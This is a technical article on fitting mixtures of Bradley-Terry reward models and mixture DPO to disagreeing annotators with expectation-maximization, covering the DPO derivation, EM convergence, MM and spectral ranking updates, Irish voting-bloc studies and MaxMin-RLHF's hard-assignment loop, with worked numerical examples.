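# Expectation-maximization training of mixture Bradley-Terry reward models and mixture DPO

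## Learning from comparisons when annotators disagree

Mixture Bradley-Terry reward models and mixture DPO are methods for training language models on human preference data when annotators disagree. Ordinary preference training fits one scoring function, called a *reward model*, to everyone's judgements. The mixture methods instead assume that there are K *types* of annotator, that annotators of the same type share a reward function, and that each annotator's type is unknown. They fit K reward models or, with direct preference optimization (DPO), K complete language models. Most use expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting each type's model.

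### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward models are trained on comparisons, each of which records one annotator's judgement that response A to a prompt is better than response B. People find comparing responses much easier than writing a good one or giving each a calibrated score. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. Other projects show two responses and a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers have still reduced these answers to a binary signal before training the reward model, which discards how strongly the annotator preferred one response.

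Annotators often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the rate in an earlier summarization project was 72% (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Random error could explain such rates. If all annotators preferred the same response in each pair but picked it only 84% of the time, they would agree about 73% of the time. Groups of annotators with stable, opposite preferences could also produce the same rate.

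The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount; Zermelo's term for the scores was "playing strengths". Applied to language models, it gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability that A beats B a function of the difference between their rewards:

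$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a reward gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into 0.73 and a gap of 2.2 into 0.9. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the gaps and probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards.

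A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the rewards under which the observed choices were most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one rejected, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

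Before averaging, a comparison adds 0.11 to this loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gave it probability 0.1.

### From a reward model to a policy

The reward model is a means to an end. What developers want is a *policy*, meaning a language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. They start from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and look for the policy that maximizes

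$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this term, the policy could drift toward odd text on which the reward model gives high scores but was never accurate. In the classical pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the objective by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy.

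Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective has a known exact solution. Define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra rewrites the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The policy appears only in the divergence, which is never negative and equals zero exactly when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$.

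This formula is of little use in the forward direction, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but policies:

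$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the *implicit reward* of the policy. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than under the reference. DPO is therefore still Bradley-Terry fitting, with a language model in place of the scoring function. It has the same problems as a single Bradley-Terry model when annotators disagree, and a fix for one carries over to the other with little change.

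### One reward model for a divided population

Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1. By the logistic formula the majority's reward gap is $\log(0.9/0.1) = +2.20$ and the minority's is $-2.20$. Pool the comparisons, and A wins at a rate of

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

A single reward gap $d$ then has expected loss $-0.74 \log \sigma(d) - 0.26 \log \sigma(-d)$, which is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.74$, at $d = \log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. Nobody in the population has this gap, and the average gap is 1.32.

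More data does not help. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the general result that the loss for a single reward model is lowest when its preference probabilities equal the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by the groups' shares. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no Bradley-Terry model can match the observed rates, training finds the one closest to them in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

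Adding a third response C is enough to produce such a mismatch. If the majority prefers B to C by another 2.20 and the minority again has the opposite gap, the pooled rate for B over C is also 0.74. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits both rates has to put A ahead of C by 2.09, a win rate of 0.89. The actual pooled rate is 0.79, because the 20% who prefer C still choose it however large the majority's gap is. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove in general that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models.

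Training a policy on the pooled reward makes matters worse for the minority. If the reference policy finds A and B equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward gap of 1.05 gives the optimal policy odds of about 35,000 to one in favour of A. B almost disappears from the output, even though it received 26% of the votes. The policy that would suit the minority has odds of several billion to one in favour of B. With $\beta = 1$, the policy trained on the pooled reward would produce B 26% of the time, so the result depends heavily on how close training keeps the policy to the reference.

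In the example, the pooled fit at least matches the majority's preference. But it can also go against the average reward, as *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows with two types of people whose preferences differ in strength. Suppose 70% of people prefer an option by a gap of 1 and 30% oppose it by a gap of 10. The average gap is $-2.3$, yet the pooled rate is 0.51, and the fitted reward is just above zero. The fit underweights strong preferences because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. Someone who would reject the option almost every time moves the pooled rate hardly more than someone who would reject it 95% of the time. How much this matters depends on whether a reward gap measures how much a person cares or only how consistently they choose, which cannot be determined from the comparisons alone.

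Shirali and colleagues show that, in the limit of unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. In one example, a third of annotators strongly like long summaries, a third strongly like short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. DPO ranks medium first, although its average reward is the lowest of the three. The ranking also depends on which alternatives were sampled for the dataset. In another example, raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

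Mixture models would have little practical use if annotators disagreed mostly out of carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in about 39% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. In a sample of disagreements they sorted by cause, verbosity played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. A preference for short answers could well be a lasting trait of a person, which is what a type is meant to capture. Some of the other causes fit less well. In about a fifth of cases, the prompt was ambiguous and each response answered a reasonable reading of it, and the same annotator might favor a different reading next time.

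Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on these datasets. The models' reward gaps between the two responses were about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label. By the pooled-rate arithmetic, an evenly split pair should get a gap near zero, so the models did worse than predicted. Presumably a network that has to infer rewards from text, with a handful of labels per pair, does not learn which pairs are contested.

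### The mixture likelihood

The mixture approach keeps the Bradley-Terry model for each type and gives up the assumption that there is only one type. Type $k$ has its own reward function $r_k$ and a *mixture weight* $\eta_k$, its share of the population; the weights sum to one. Let annotator $i$ make $m_i$ comparisons, and write

$$p_k(i,j) = \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^l_{ij})\big)$$

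for the probability that a person of type $k$ would make the choice annotator $i$ made in comparison $j$. Since nobody observed the types, the probability of the data has to sum over them. This sum is the *marginal likelihood*, and it comes in two forms, depending on what receives a type.

In the annotator-level form, each person has one type for good. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, set out the process: draw a type for the annotator once, then draw all of that annotator's choices from the type's reward function. They assume that prompts go to annotators at random, so that which prompts a person saw carries no information about the person's type. The likelihood is

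$$L_{\text{annotator}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_k(i,j).$$

In the comparison-level form, every comparison gets a type of its own, including two comparisons by the same person:

$$L_{\text{comparison}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \; \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \, p_k(i,j).$$

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) uses this version and also lets the weights depend on the prompt. This approach suits cases where the type depends more on the task than on the person, for instance when one reward function applies to coding questions and another to creative writing.

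The two likelihoods differ only in where the product over $j$ appears, but this changes what can be learned from the data. If an annotator chooses B on three prompts where the two types split as in the earlier example, the comparison-level likelihood of those choices is $0.26^3$, or 0.018. The annotator-level likelihood is $0.8 \times 0.1^3 + 0.2 \times 0.9^3$, or 0.147, about eight times as high. Three B choices are fairly common when one annotator in five belongs to a minority that usually prefers B, but rare if the type is drawn again for each comparison.

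Computing the annotator-level form requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. An arbitrary identifier, such as "annotator 17", is enough. The person's age, politics and taste in summaries can remain unknown, because the formula sums over the possible types. Without identifiers, a good deal of information is lost. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous binary choices cannot separate lasting disagreement from noise on a given question, whereas asking the same annotator twice can. In the 80/20 population, two different people disagree about A and B 38% of the time, but one person asked twice gives conflicting answers only 18% of the time. If everyone chose A with probability 0.74, both figures would be 38%.

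Annotator identifiers are easy to keep, but dataset publishers often omit them or merge the labels. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were available only with aggregated annotations until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones. If each annotator contributes only one comparison, identifiers add nothing, because the likelihood is the same with or without them. Whether the annotator types can be recovered at all from such data is a separate and harder question.

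Even with good data, the reward functions and weights are hard to estimate because both the K models and the annotators' types are unknown, and each is easy to find only once the other is known. Given the models, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an annotator belongs to each type. In the example, an annotator who has chosen B once belongs to the minority with probability $0.18/0.26$, about 69%, and after three choices of B out of three the probability is above 99%. Once the types are known, the data can be split by type and each part used for ordinary Bradley-Terry or DPO training. Gradient descent could maximize the marginal likelihood directly, but the logarithm of a sum does not break up into separate terms for each type, and Bohne and colleagues cite unstable gradients as a reason to avoid this approach. The EM algorithm starts from a guess at the models, then alternates between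 estimating the type probabilities from the current models and refitting the models using those probabilities.

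## The EM algorithm and mixtures of ranking models before 2024

Statisticians alternated between guessing group memberships and refitting each group's model well before the method had a name. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named it and gave it a general theory in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*. They list several earlier authors who had fitted mixtures of normal, Poisson or binomial distributions this way. One of them, Hasselblad, reported that the likelihood went up at every step in practice, but none of them proved it. Baum and colleagues proved it in 1970 for one unusual special case. The general proof is short and applies directly to a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

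### The lower bound and the two steps

Let $\theta$ stand for everything to be estimated, meaning the K reward functions and the mixture weights. Write $P_k(i) = \prod_j p_k(i,j)$ for the probability that a person of type $k$ would make all of annotator $i$'s choices. The logarithm of the annotator-level marginal likelihood is then

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \log \sum_k \eta_k P_k(i).$$

EM gets around the sum inside the logarithm with a lower bound. For each annotator, choose any K positive numbers $q_{ik}$ that sum to one. Multiplying and dividing by $q_{ik}$ turns the inner sum into a weighted average, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

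$$\log \sum_k q_{ik}\,\frac{\eta_k P_k(i)}{q_{ik}} \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{\eta_k P_k(i)}{q_{ik}}.$$

Call the right-hand side, summed over annotators, $B(q,\theta)$. For each annotator, the gap between the two sides is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q_i$ to the posterior distribution over that annotator's type. The gap closes exactly when $q_{ik}$ equals

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k P_k(i)}{\sum_l \eta_l P_l(i)}.$$

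This is Bayes' rule with the mixture weight as the prior, and $\gamma_{ik}$ is the *responsibility* of type $k$ for annotator $i$. The *E-step* computes the responsibilities from the current models.

The *M-step* holds the responsibilities fixed and maximizes the bound over $\theta$. Apart from terms that do not involve $\theta$, the bound is

$$\sum_k \Big[ \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \log \eta_k \;+\; \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log p_k(i,j) \Big].$$

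The weights and the reward functions now appear in separate terms. The best new weight for a type is its average responsibility, $\eta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$. The best new reward functions come from K separate Bradley-Terry fits. Each fit uses the whole dataset and counts annotator $i$'s comparisons in proportion to $\gamma_{ik}$. Under this soft assignment, the comparisons of an annotator with responsibilities 0.7 and 0.3 are multiplied by 0.7 in one fit's log-likelihood and by 0.3 in the other's.

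To see that the marginal likelihood never falls, write $\theta^t$ for the estimates before an iteration, $\gamma^t$ for the responsibilities they imply and $\theta^{t+1}$ for the estimates after it. Then

$$\ell(\theta^{t+1}) \;\ge\; B(\gamma^t, \theta^{t+1}) \;\ge\; B(\gamma^t, \theta^t) \;=\; \ell(\theta^t).$$

The first inequality holds because $B$ is a lower bound everywhere, the second because the M-step maximized $B$, and the equality because the E-step made $B$ equal the log-likelihood at the current estimates. Dempster and colleagues instead wrote the log-likelihood as the expected log-likelihood of the complete data minus a second term, and used Jensen's inequality to show that this second term is largest at the current estimates.

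For the comparison-level likelihood, the derivation is the same with $p_k(i,j)$ in place of $P_k(i)$. Every comparison then gets responsibilities of its own.

### One iteration by hand

Suppose three annotators each judge response A against response B four times, and choose A four, three and zero times. There are two types. Start with equal weights and guess that type 1 chooses A with probability 0.7 and type 2 with probability 0.4. The E-step takes one line per annotator:

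| Annotator | Times A chosen | Probability under type 1 | Probability under type 2 | Responsibility of type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | $0.7^4 = 0.2401$ | $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ | 0.904 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | $0.7^3 \times 0.3 = 0.1029$ | $0.4^3 \times 0.6 = 0.0384$ | 0.728 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | $0.3^4 = 0.0081$ | $0.6^4 = 0.1296$ | 0.059 |

The equal weights cancel, so the first responsibility is $0.2401/(0.2401+0.0256)$, and likewise for the others.

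In the M-step, the new weight of type 1 is the average of the last column, 0.564. Its new win rate for A is the weighted number of A choices divided by the weighted number of comparisons:

$$\frac{0.904 \times 4 + 0.728 \times 3 + 0.059 \times 0}{4 \times (0.904 + 0.728 + 0.059)} = 0.858.$$

The same calculation with the type 2 responsibilities (0.096, 0.272 and 0.941) gives 0.229. The log odds of these rates are the new reward gaps. Type 1 now prefers A by about 1.8, up from 0.85, and type 2 prefers B by about 1.2, up from 0.41. The log-likelihood has risen from −7.34 to −5.96, which makes the data about four times as probable. The probability of the second annotator's record has fallen from 0.071 to 0.055, which can happen because EM guarantees only that the likelihood of the whole dataset does not fall.

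A second iteration gives rates of 0.879 and 0.055, and a third gives 0.875 and 0.0008. Type 1 increasingly represents the first two annotators, who chose A seven times out of eight. Type 2 increasingly represents the third annotator, who never chose A, and its reward gap has gone from −1.2 to about −7 in two iterations. The gap will keep growing in magnitude without limit, because lowering this type's probability of choosing A always increases the likelihood slightly.

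### What a rising likelihood does not guarantee

In that example the log-likelihood converges to about −4.92, but the estimates don't converge because one reward gap goes to minus infinity. Estimates can also fail to converge for subtler reasons, and mathematicians are still working out when they do converge. *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (Noll, 2026) studies the convergence of the estimates, rather than the likelihood, under conditions on the kind of function the log-likelihood is. A practical way to prevent infinite gaps is to use a prior that makes extreme rewards unlikely. Dempster and colleagues note that the proof still holds when the log of the prior is added to the M-step objective, but the quantity that rises at every step is then the likelihood times the prior.

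EM may also fail to find the best fit. If both types start with the same win rate, each annotator's responsibilities equal the mixture weights, and both types get the same pooled refit of 7/12. Further iterations change nothing, so the log-likelihood stays at −8.15, far below what two distinct types can reach. This point is a saddle, and any difference between the starting rates would let EM move away from it. A local maximum is harder to escape, and the fit EM reaches depends on its starting values.

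How fast EM converges depends on how much information the missing types would have added. Dempster and colleagues show that, close to the solution, each iteration shrinks the error by a factor equal to the fraction of information that is missing. In their opening example, which uses genetic data on 197 animals, the factor is 0.13, and eight iterations give seven correct decimals. An annotator with forty comparisons usually has a responsibility near 0 or 1, so little information is missing. EM can converge slowly when each annotator has only two comparisons, because most responsibilities stay well away from 0 and 1.

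### Hunter's updates and the Irish voting blocs

The M-step was easy in the example because there were only two responses. With many items, even an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit has no closed-form solution. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, set out a family of simple updates for it, which can also take the weights that EM supplies. Give each item $a$ a strength $s_a = e^{r_a}$, so that $a$ beats $b$ with probability $s_a/(s_a+s_b)$. For one type, let $w_{ab}$ be the total responsibility attached to the comparisons in which $a$ beat $b$. The M-step has to maximize

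$$\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\big[\log s_a - \log(s_a + s_b)\big].$$

The second logarithm is the obstacle, since it ties the strengths of different items together. But the logarithm lies below each of its tangents, so replacing $\log(s_a+s_b)$ by its tangent at the current strengths gives a lower bound that touches the objective there. In this bound each strength appears by itself, and setting the derivative to zero gives

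$$s_a^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_b w_{ab}}{\sum_{b \neq a} (w_{ab}+w_{ba})/(s_a + s_b)}.$$

The numerator is the item's number of wins, and the denominator is a weighted count of its comparisons, with more weight on those against weaker opponents. MM stands for minorization-maximization, which means building a lower bound that touches the objective at the current estimate and then maximizing that bound. EM is a special case of MM in which the bound comes from Jensen's inequality. Fitting a mixture this way therefore runs one MM loop inside another.

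For a single type, Hunter proves that the updates reach the unique maximum from any starting point if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. The third annotator's choices break this condition, so the reward gap of type 2 had no finite limit. Every M-step was solvable while type 2 still had some responsibility for the other two annotators, because of their A choices.

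Hunter's method also covers the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The top item wins against all the others, the second against those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to strength. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking from strongest to weakest has probability $\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$. On the results of 36 NASCAR races with 83 drivers, the MM updates converged in 26 iterations and needed 0.22 million arithmetic operations, compared with 14.45 million for a version of Newton's method. Hunter warns that MM often takes several hundred iterations and that slow convergence is probably its main drawback.

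Irish voters rank the candidates, so mixtures of ranking models suit Irish election data. Gormley and Murphy (2007), in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, fitted mixtures in which each type is a voting bloc with its own strengths for the candidates. Each voter contributes one ranking, so assigning a type to each voter is the same as assigning one to each ranking. Besides Plackett-Luce, they used Benter's model, which was originally meant for horse races and allows later choices to be more random than earlier ones. They ran EM with MM updates in the M-step and chose the number of blocs with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes each extra parameter.

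They first looked at eight polls from the 1997 presidential campaign, the last of them an exit poll of 2,498 voters. A single bloc was enough for the first two polls, but the exit poll had four. One, with 23% of voters, strongly favored Mary Banotti, and another, with 27%, strongly favored Mary McAleese, who won. A third bloc of 36% leaned towards McAleese but also gave Banotti a good deal of support, and the last 14% favored the conservative Rosemary Scallon. For several of the earlier polls, the best mixture included a "noise" bloc that ranked candidates at random, and in early October this bloc held 40% of respondents.

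The second dataset was much larger, containing the 29,988 valid ballots cast in the Dublin West constituency in 2002. The model with fifteen blocs had the best BIC. Two blocs, with 10% and 9% of the voters, gave almost all their support to the two candidates of Fianna Fáil, the largest party. They differed mainly in their next preference, which in one bloc went strongly to the Progressive Democrats, who had been governing in coalition with Fianna Fáil. First preferences alone would hardly have separated these voters. A longer ranking carries more information about a person's type, much as several comparisons from one annotator do.

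The number of blocs, fifteen, is less certain. Gormley and Murphy also tried cross-validation, which picks the number of blocs that best predicts ballots left out of the fit. It always chose the largest number they had tried. They judged this to be overfitting and used BIC instead, which selected fewer blocs that matched what political scientists believed about Irish voters. But if adding blocs keeps improving predictions of unseen ballots, voters may differ more gradually than a handful of types can describe. Nobody knew any voter's true bloc, so the study could not check the assignments directly.

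The noise bloc has proved useful for comparisons too. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that a rater follows a shared Bradley-Terry model with personal probability $q$ and otherwise flips a coin. Their E-step computes each comparison's responsibility, the probability that the rater followed the model rather than flipping a coin. If $q$ is 0.8 and the rater's choice had probability 0.9 under the Bradley-Terry model, the responsibility is $0.72/(0.72+0.10)$, or 0.88. For a choice with probability 0.1, it is 0.44. The M-step weights each choice by its responsibility, using a version of Hunter's update with priors on the strengths and on $q$. This handles careless raters well, but the model has only one set of tastes, so a careful rater with minority tastes looks much like one who is guessing.

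### Longer rankings and faster M-steps

Because MM updates inside EM become very slow as the number of items grows, several groups replaced the M-step objective with one that is easier to optimize. EM-GMM adjusts each type's strengths until the predicted win rate for every pair is close to the responsibility-weighted rate in the data. EM-CML breaks each ranking into all its pairs and treats them as if they were independent comparisons. Both can be faster, but neither maximizes the bound derived above, so the monotonicity proof does not apply and they may converge to a point other than the maximum of the likelihood.

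Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, found a faster way to solve the original M-step. They start from a clustering of the rankings instead of random guesses, and then run EM with a weighted form of Luce spectral ranking (LSR), an existing method for fitting one Plackett-Luce model. LSR imagines a walker who moves between items and tends to step from an item to those that beat it. Strong items attract the walker and weak ones lose it, so the share of time spent at each item gives an estimate of its strength. For comparisons, the rate of moving from $a$ to $b$ is $w_{ba}/(s_a+s_b)$. The long-run shares balance the flow into and out of each item:

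$$\sum_b w_{ab}\,\frac{s_b}{s_a+s_b} = \sum_b w_{ba}\,\frac{s_a}{s_a+s_b}.$$

This is also the condition for the derivative of the weighted log-likelihood to be zero. Because the rates depend on the strengths, the algorithm computes the shares, uses them as the new strengths, and repeats until they stop changing. Nguyen and Zhang prove that the result is the exact weighted maximum-likelihood estimate, the same estimate the MM updates converge to.

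They compared the methods on election data, a survey of sushi preferences and movie rankings. The table gives the average log-probability of a held-out ranking (higher is better) and the time each method took.

| Dataset | Items | EM-LSR | EM-CML | EM with MM updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA election | 5 | −4.62, 10 min | −4.66, 33 s | −4.61, 2.6 h |
| Sushi | 10 | −13.64, 12 min | −14.00, 25 s | −13.77, 20 min |
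| Movies | 25 | −49.19, 62 min | −50.10, 41 min | −49.19, 17.5 h |
| Movies | 100 | −325.9, 3.2 h | −329.6, 7.6 h | timed out |
| Movies | 200 | −787.2, 6.8 h | −799.0, 22.6 h | timed out |

On short rankings, EM-CML is by far the fastest method and loses little accuracy. The scores in the first row differ very little, and all the mixtures do only slightly better than guessing a random order of five items, which would score −4.79. With 100 movies or more, Nguyen and Zhang's method is both faster and more accurate than EM-CML. Few viewers have rated all of any given 100 movies, so Nguyen and Zhang filled in the missing ratings with a statistical model and sorted the movies by the completed ratings. The results on these longer rankings are therefore good evidence about computing time, but weaker evidence about how well mixtures describe human taste.

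They also tested a shortcut that Liu and colleagues had used in 2019, which randomly assigns each ranking to one type, using its responsibilities as the probabilities, and then fits each type only to the rankings assigned to it. The shortcut saved little time, and its estimates were worse, so in this setting assigning each ranking entirely to one type reduced accuracy, at least when the type was chosen at random.

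Faster M-steps do not settle whether rankings contain enough information to identify the types, which Zhao, Piech and Xia studied in 2016. They also left the theory of the algorithms incomplete. In their September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues still list efficient algorithms with proven convergence for Bradley-Terry mixtures as future research.

### From a table of scores to a neural network

All these methods estimate a table of strengths, with one entry for each item under each type. This works for nine candidates who appear on thousands of ballots, but not for language models, where nearly every response is new and may appear in only one comparison. Responses to different prompts are also never compared with each other, so no table could put them on one scale. In 2016, Tkachenko and Lauw took an intermediate step by computing each item's strength from a list of its features, with separate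 coefficients for each type. A neural reward model computes the reward from the text itself. Fang and colleagues point out that disconnected comparisons stop being a problem once all prompts share one reward function, because what the model learns from one prompt can carry over to others.

With neural reward models, the E-step hardly changes. Each of the K models scores both responses in every comparison, and Bayes' rule combines these scores with the mixture weights to give the probability that each model generated the observed preference. The M-step changes much more. The log-likelihood of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model is concave in the rewards, but it can have many peaks as a function of a network's parameters, and no update is guaranteed to find the highest one. Nguyen and Zhang left combining their method with deep networks to future work. Their spectral M-step would not carry over,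 since it relies on a random walk over a fixed set of items.

The M-step can improve its objective with some gradient steps and stop without fully maximizing it. Dempster and colleagues had already allowed for this by defining a *generalized EM* algorithm as one whose M-step does not lower the objective. They recommended merely raising the objective when full maximization is too hard. The same monotonicity proof applies, because its second inequality needs only $B(\gamma^t,\theta^{t+1}) \ge B(\gamma^t,\theta^t)$.

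For a network with parameters $\phi_k$, annotator $i$'s comparison $j$ contributes this gradient to type $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik}\,\big(1 - p_k(i,j)\big)\,\nabla_{\phi_k}\big[r_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big].$$

A comparison therefore moves a type's model most when the annotator probably belongs to that type and the model gave the annotator's choice a low probability. In the three-annotator example, suppose the M-step takes one gradient step of size 0.2 on each reward gap and updates the weights exactly. The win rates move from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.743 and 0.358, and the log-likelihood rises from −7.34 to −6.92, compared with −5.96 after a full M-step.

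Generalized EM is also closer to ordinary gradient training than it looks. Differentiating the marginal log-likelihood directly gives

$$\nabla \log \sum_k \eta_k P_k(i) = \sum_k \gamma_{ik}\, \nabla \log\big(\eta_k P_k(i)\big),$$

which is exactly the gradient of the M-step objective with freshly computed responsibilities. If every E-step is followed by a single gradient step on all the parameters, EM is gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood under another name. The two part ways only when the M-step takes several steps with the same responsibilities. That saves the cost of recomputing them, and lets each type train for a while on an ordinary weighted loss. Giving up the special-purpose updates may not lose much speed either: *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that for a single Bradley-Terry model, MM converges at essentially the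 same rate as gradient descent.

EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls may not hold for neural networks. Developers train them on small random batches, and a step that helps one batch can lower the objective for the whole dataset, as can any step that is too large. Such training is not strictly generalized EM unless developers check the full objective after each M-step. A large network can also memorize the choices it trains on. In the next E-step it gives those choices probabilities close to one, so the responsibilities look certain whether or not the annotators really share a type. Developers can distinguish real types from memorized choices by testing on comparisons held out from training, but not by watching the training likelihood, which rises in both cases.

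## Early 2024: assigning each annotator to one of K reward models

In early 2024, two research groups independently fitted several reward models to comparisons from a mixed population of annotators. Both used hard assignment, in which all of an annotator's comparisons go to the model that best predicts them, and each model trains only on the comparisons assigned to it.

### The loop in MaxMin-RLHF

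Chakraborty and colleagues' version is the simpler of the two. It needs comparisons tagged with annotator identifiers, a chosen number of types K, and K pretrained reward models to start from. It then alternates between two steps.

The E-step takes each annotator in turn and multiplies together the probabilities that a given model assigns to that person's choices. It does this for all K models, and the annotator goes to the model with the largest product:

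$$z_i = \arg\max_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_k(i,j) = \arg\max_k P_k(i).$$

The M-step trains each reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. The loop repeats until it meets a convergence criterion. Afterwards, the same assignment rule can assign a new annotator to a reward model from a handful of comparisons, with no further training.

On the three annotators from the worked example of EM, who chose A four, three and zero times out of four, the loop converges after one M-step. With starting win rates of 0.7 and 0.4, the first E-step assigns the first two annotators to type 1 and the third to type 2. The refitted rates are 7/8 and 0, and the next E-step changes no assignments. EM with responsibilities was still adjusting its estimates after three iterations. However, the single M-step makes type 2's reward gap infinite, because its only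 annotator never chose A.

### A sum of maxima

The two steps climb a common objective, though it isn't the marginal likelihood. Consider the log-probability of all the data when annotator $i$ has type $z_i$, which is $\sum_i \log P_{z_i}(i)$. The E-step chooses the assignments that make this sum as large as possible for the current models. The M-step chooses the models that make it as large as possible for the current assignments. So the loop is a search for the maximum of

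$$H(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \log P_k(i).$$

This works like k-means clustering, with a reward model in place of each cluster's center. If every M-step finds the best fit, the objective never falls. Since there are only $K^n$ ways to assign $n$ annotators, the loop must then stop as long as ties don't cause cycling, though it may stop at a poor assignment. With neural networks, the M-step may not find the best fit, so the objective can fall, as it can in EM.

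The marginal likelihood has a weighted sum over types where $H$ has a maximum. If all the mixture weights equal $1/K$, the average of the $P_k(i)$ can't exceed the largest of them, and can't be less than the largest divided by K. Therefore

$$H(\theta) - n \log K \;\le\; \ell(\theta) \;\le\; H(\theta).$$

The two objectives differ by at most $\log K$ per annotator, or 0.69 for two types, however many comparisons the annotator made. This difference hardly matters when each annotator made a hundred comparisons, because the log-likelihoods are then large, but it can matter a great deal when each made only three.

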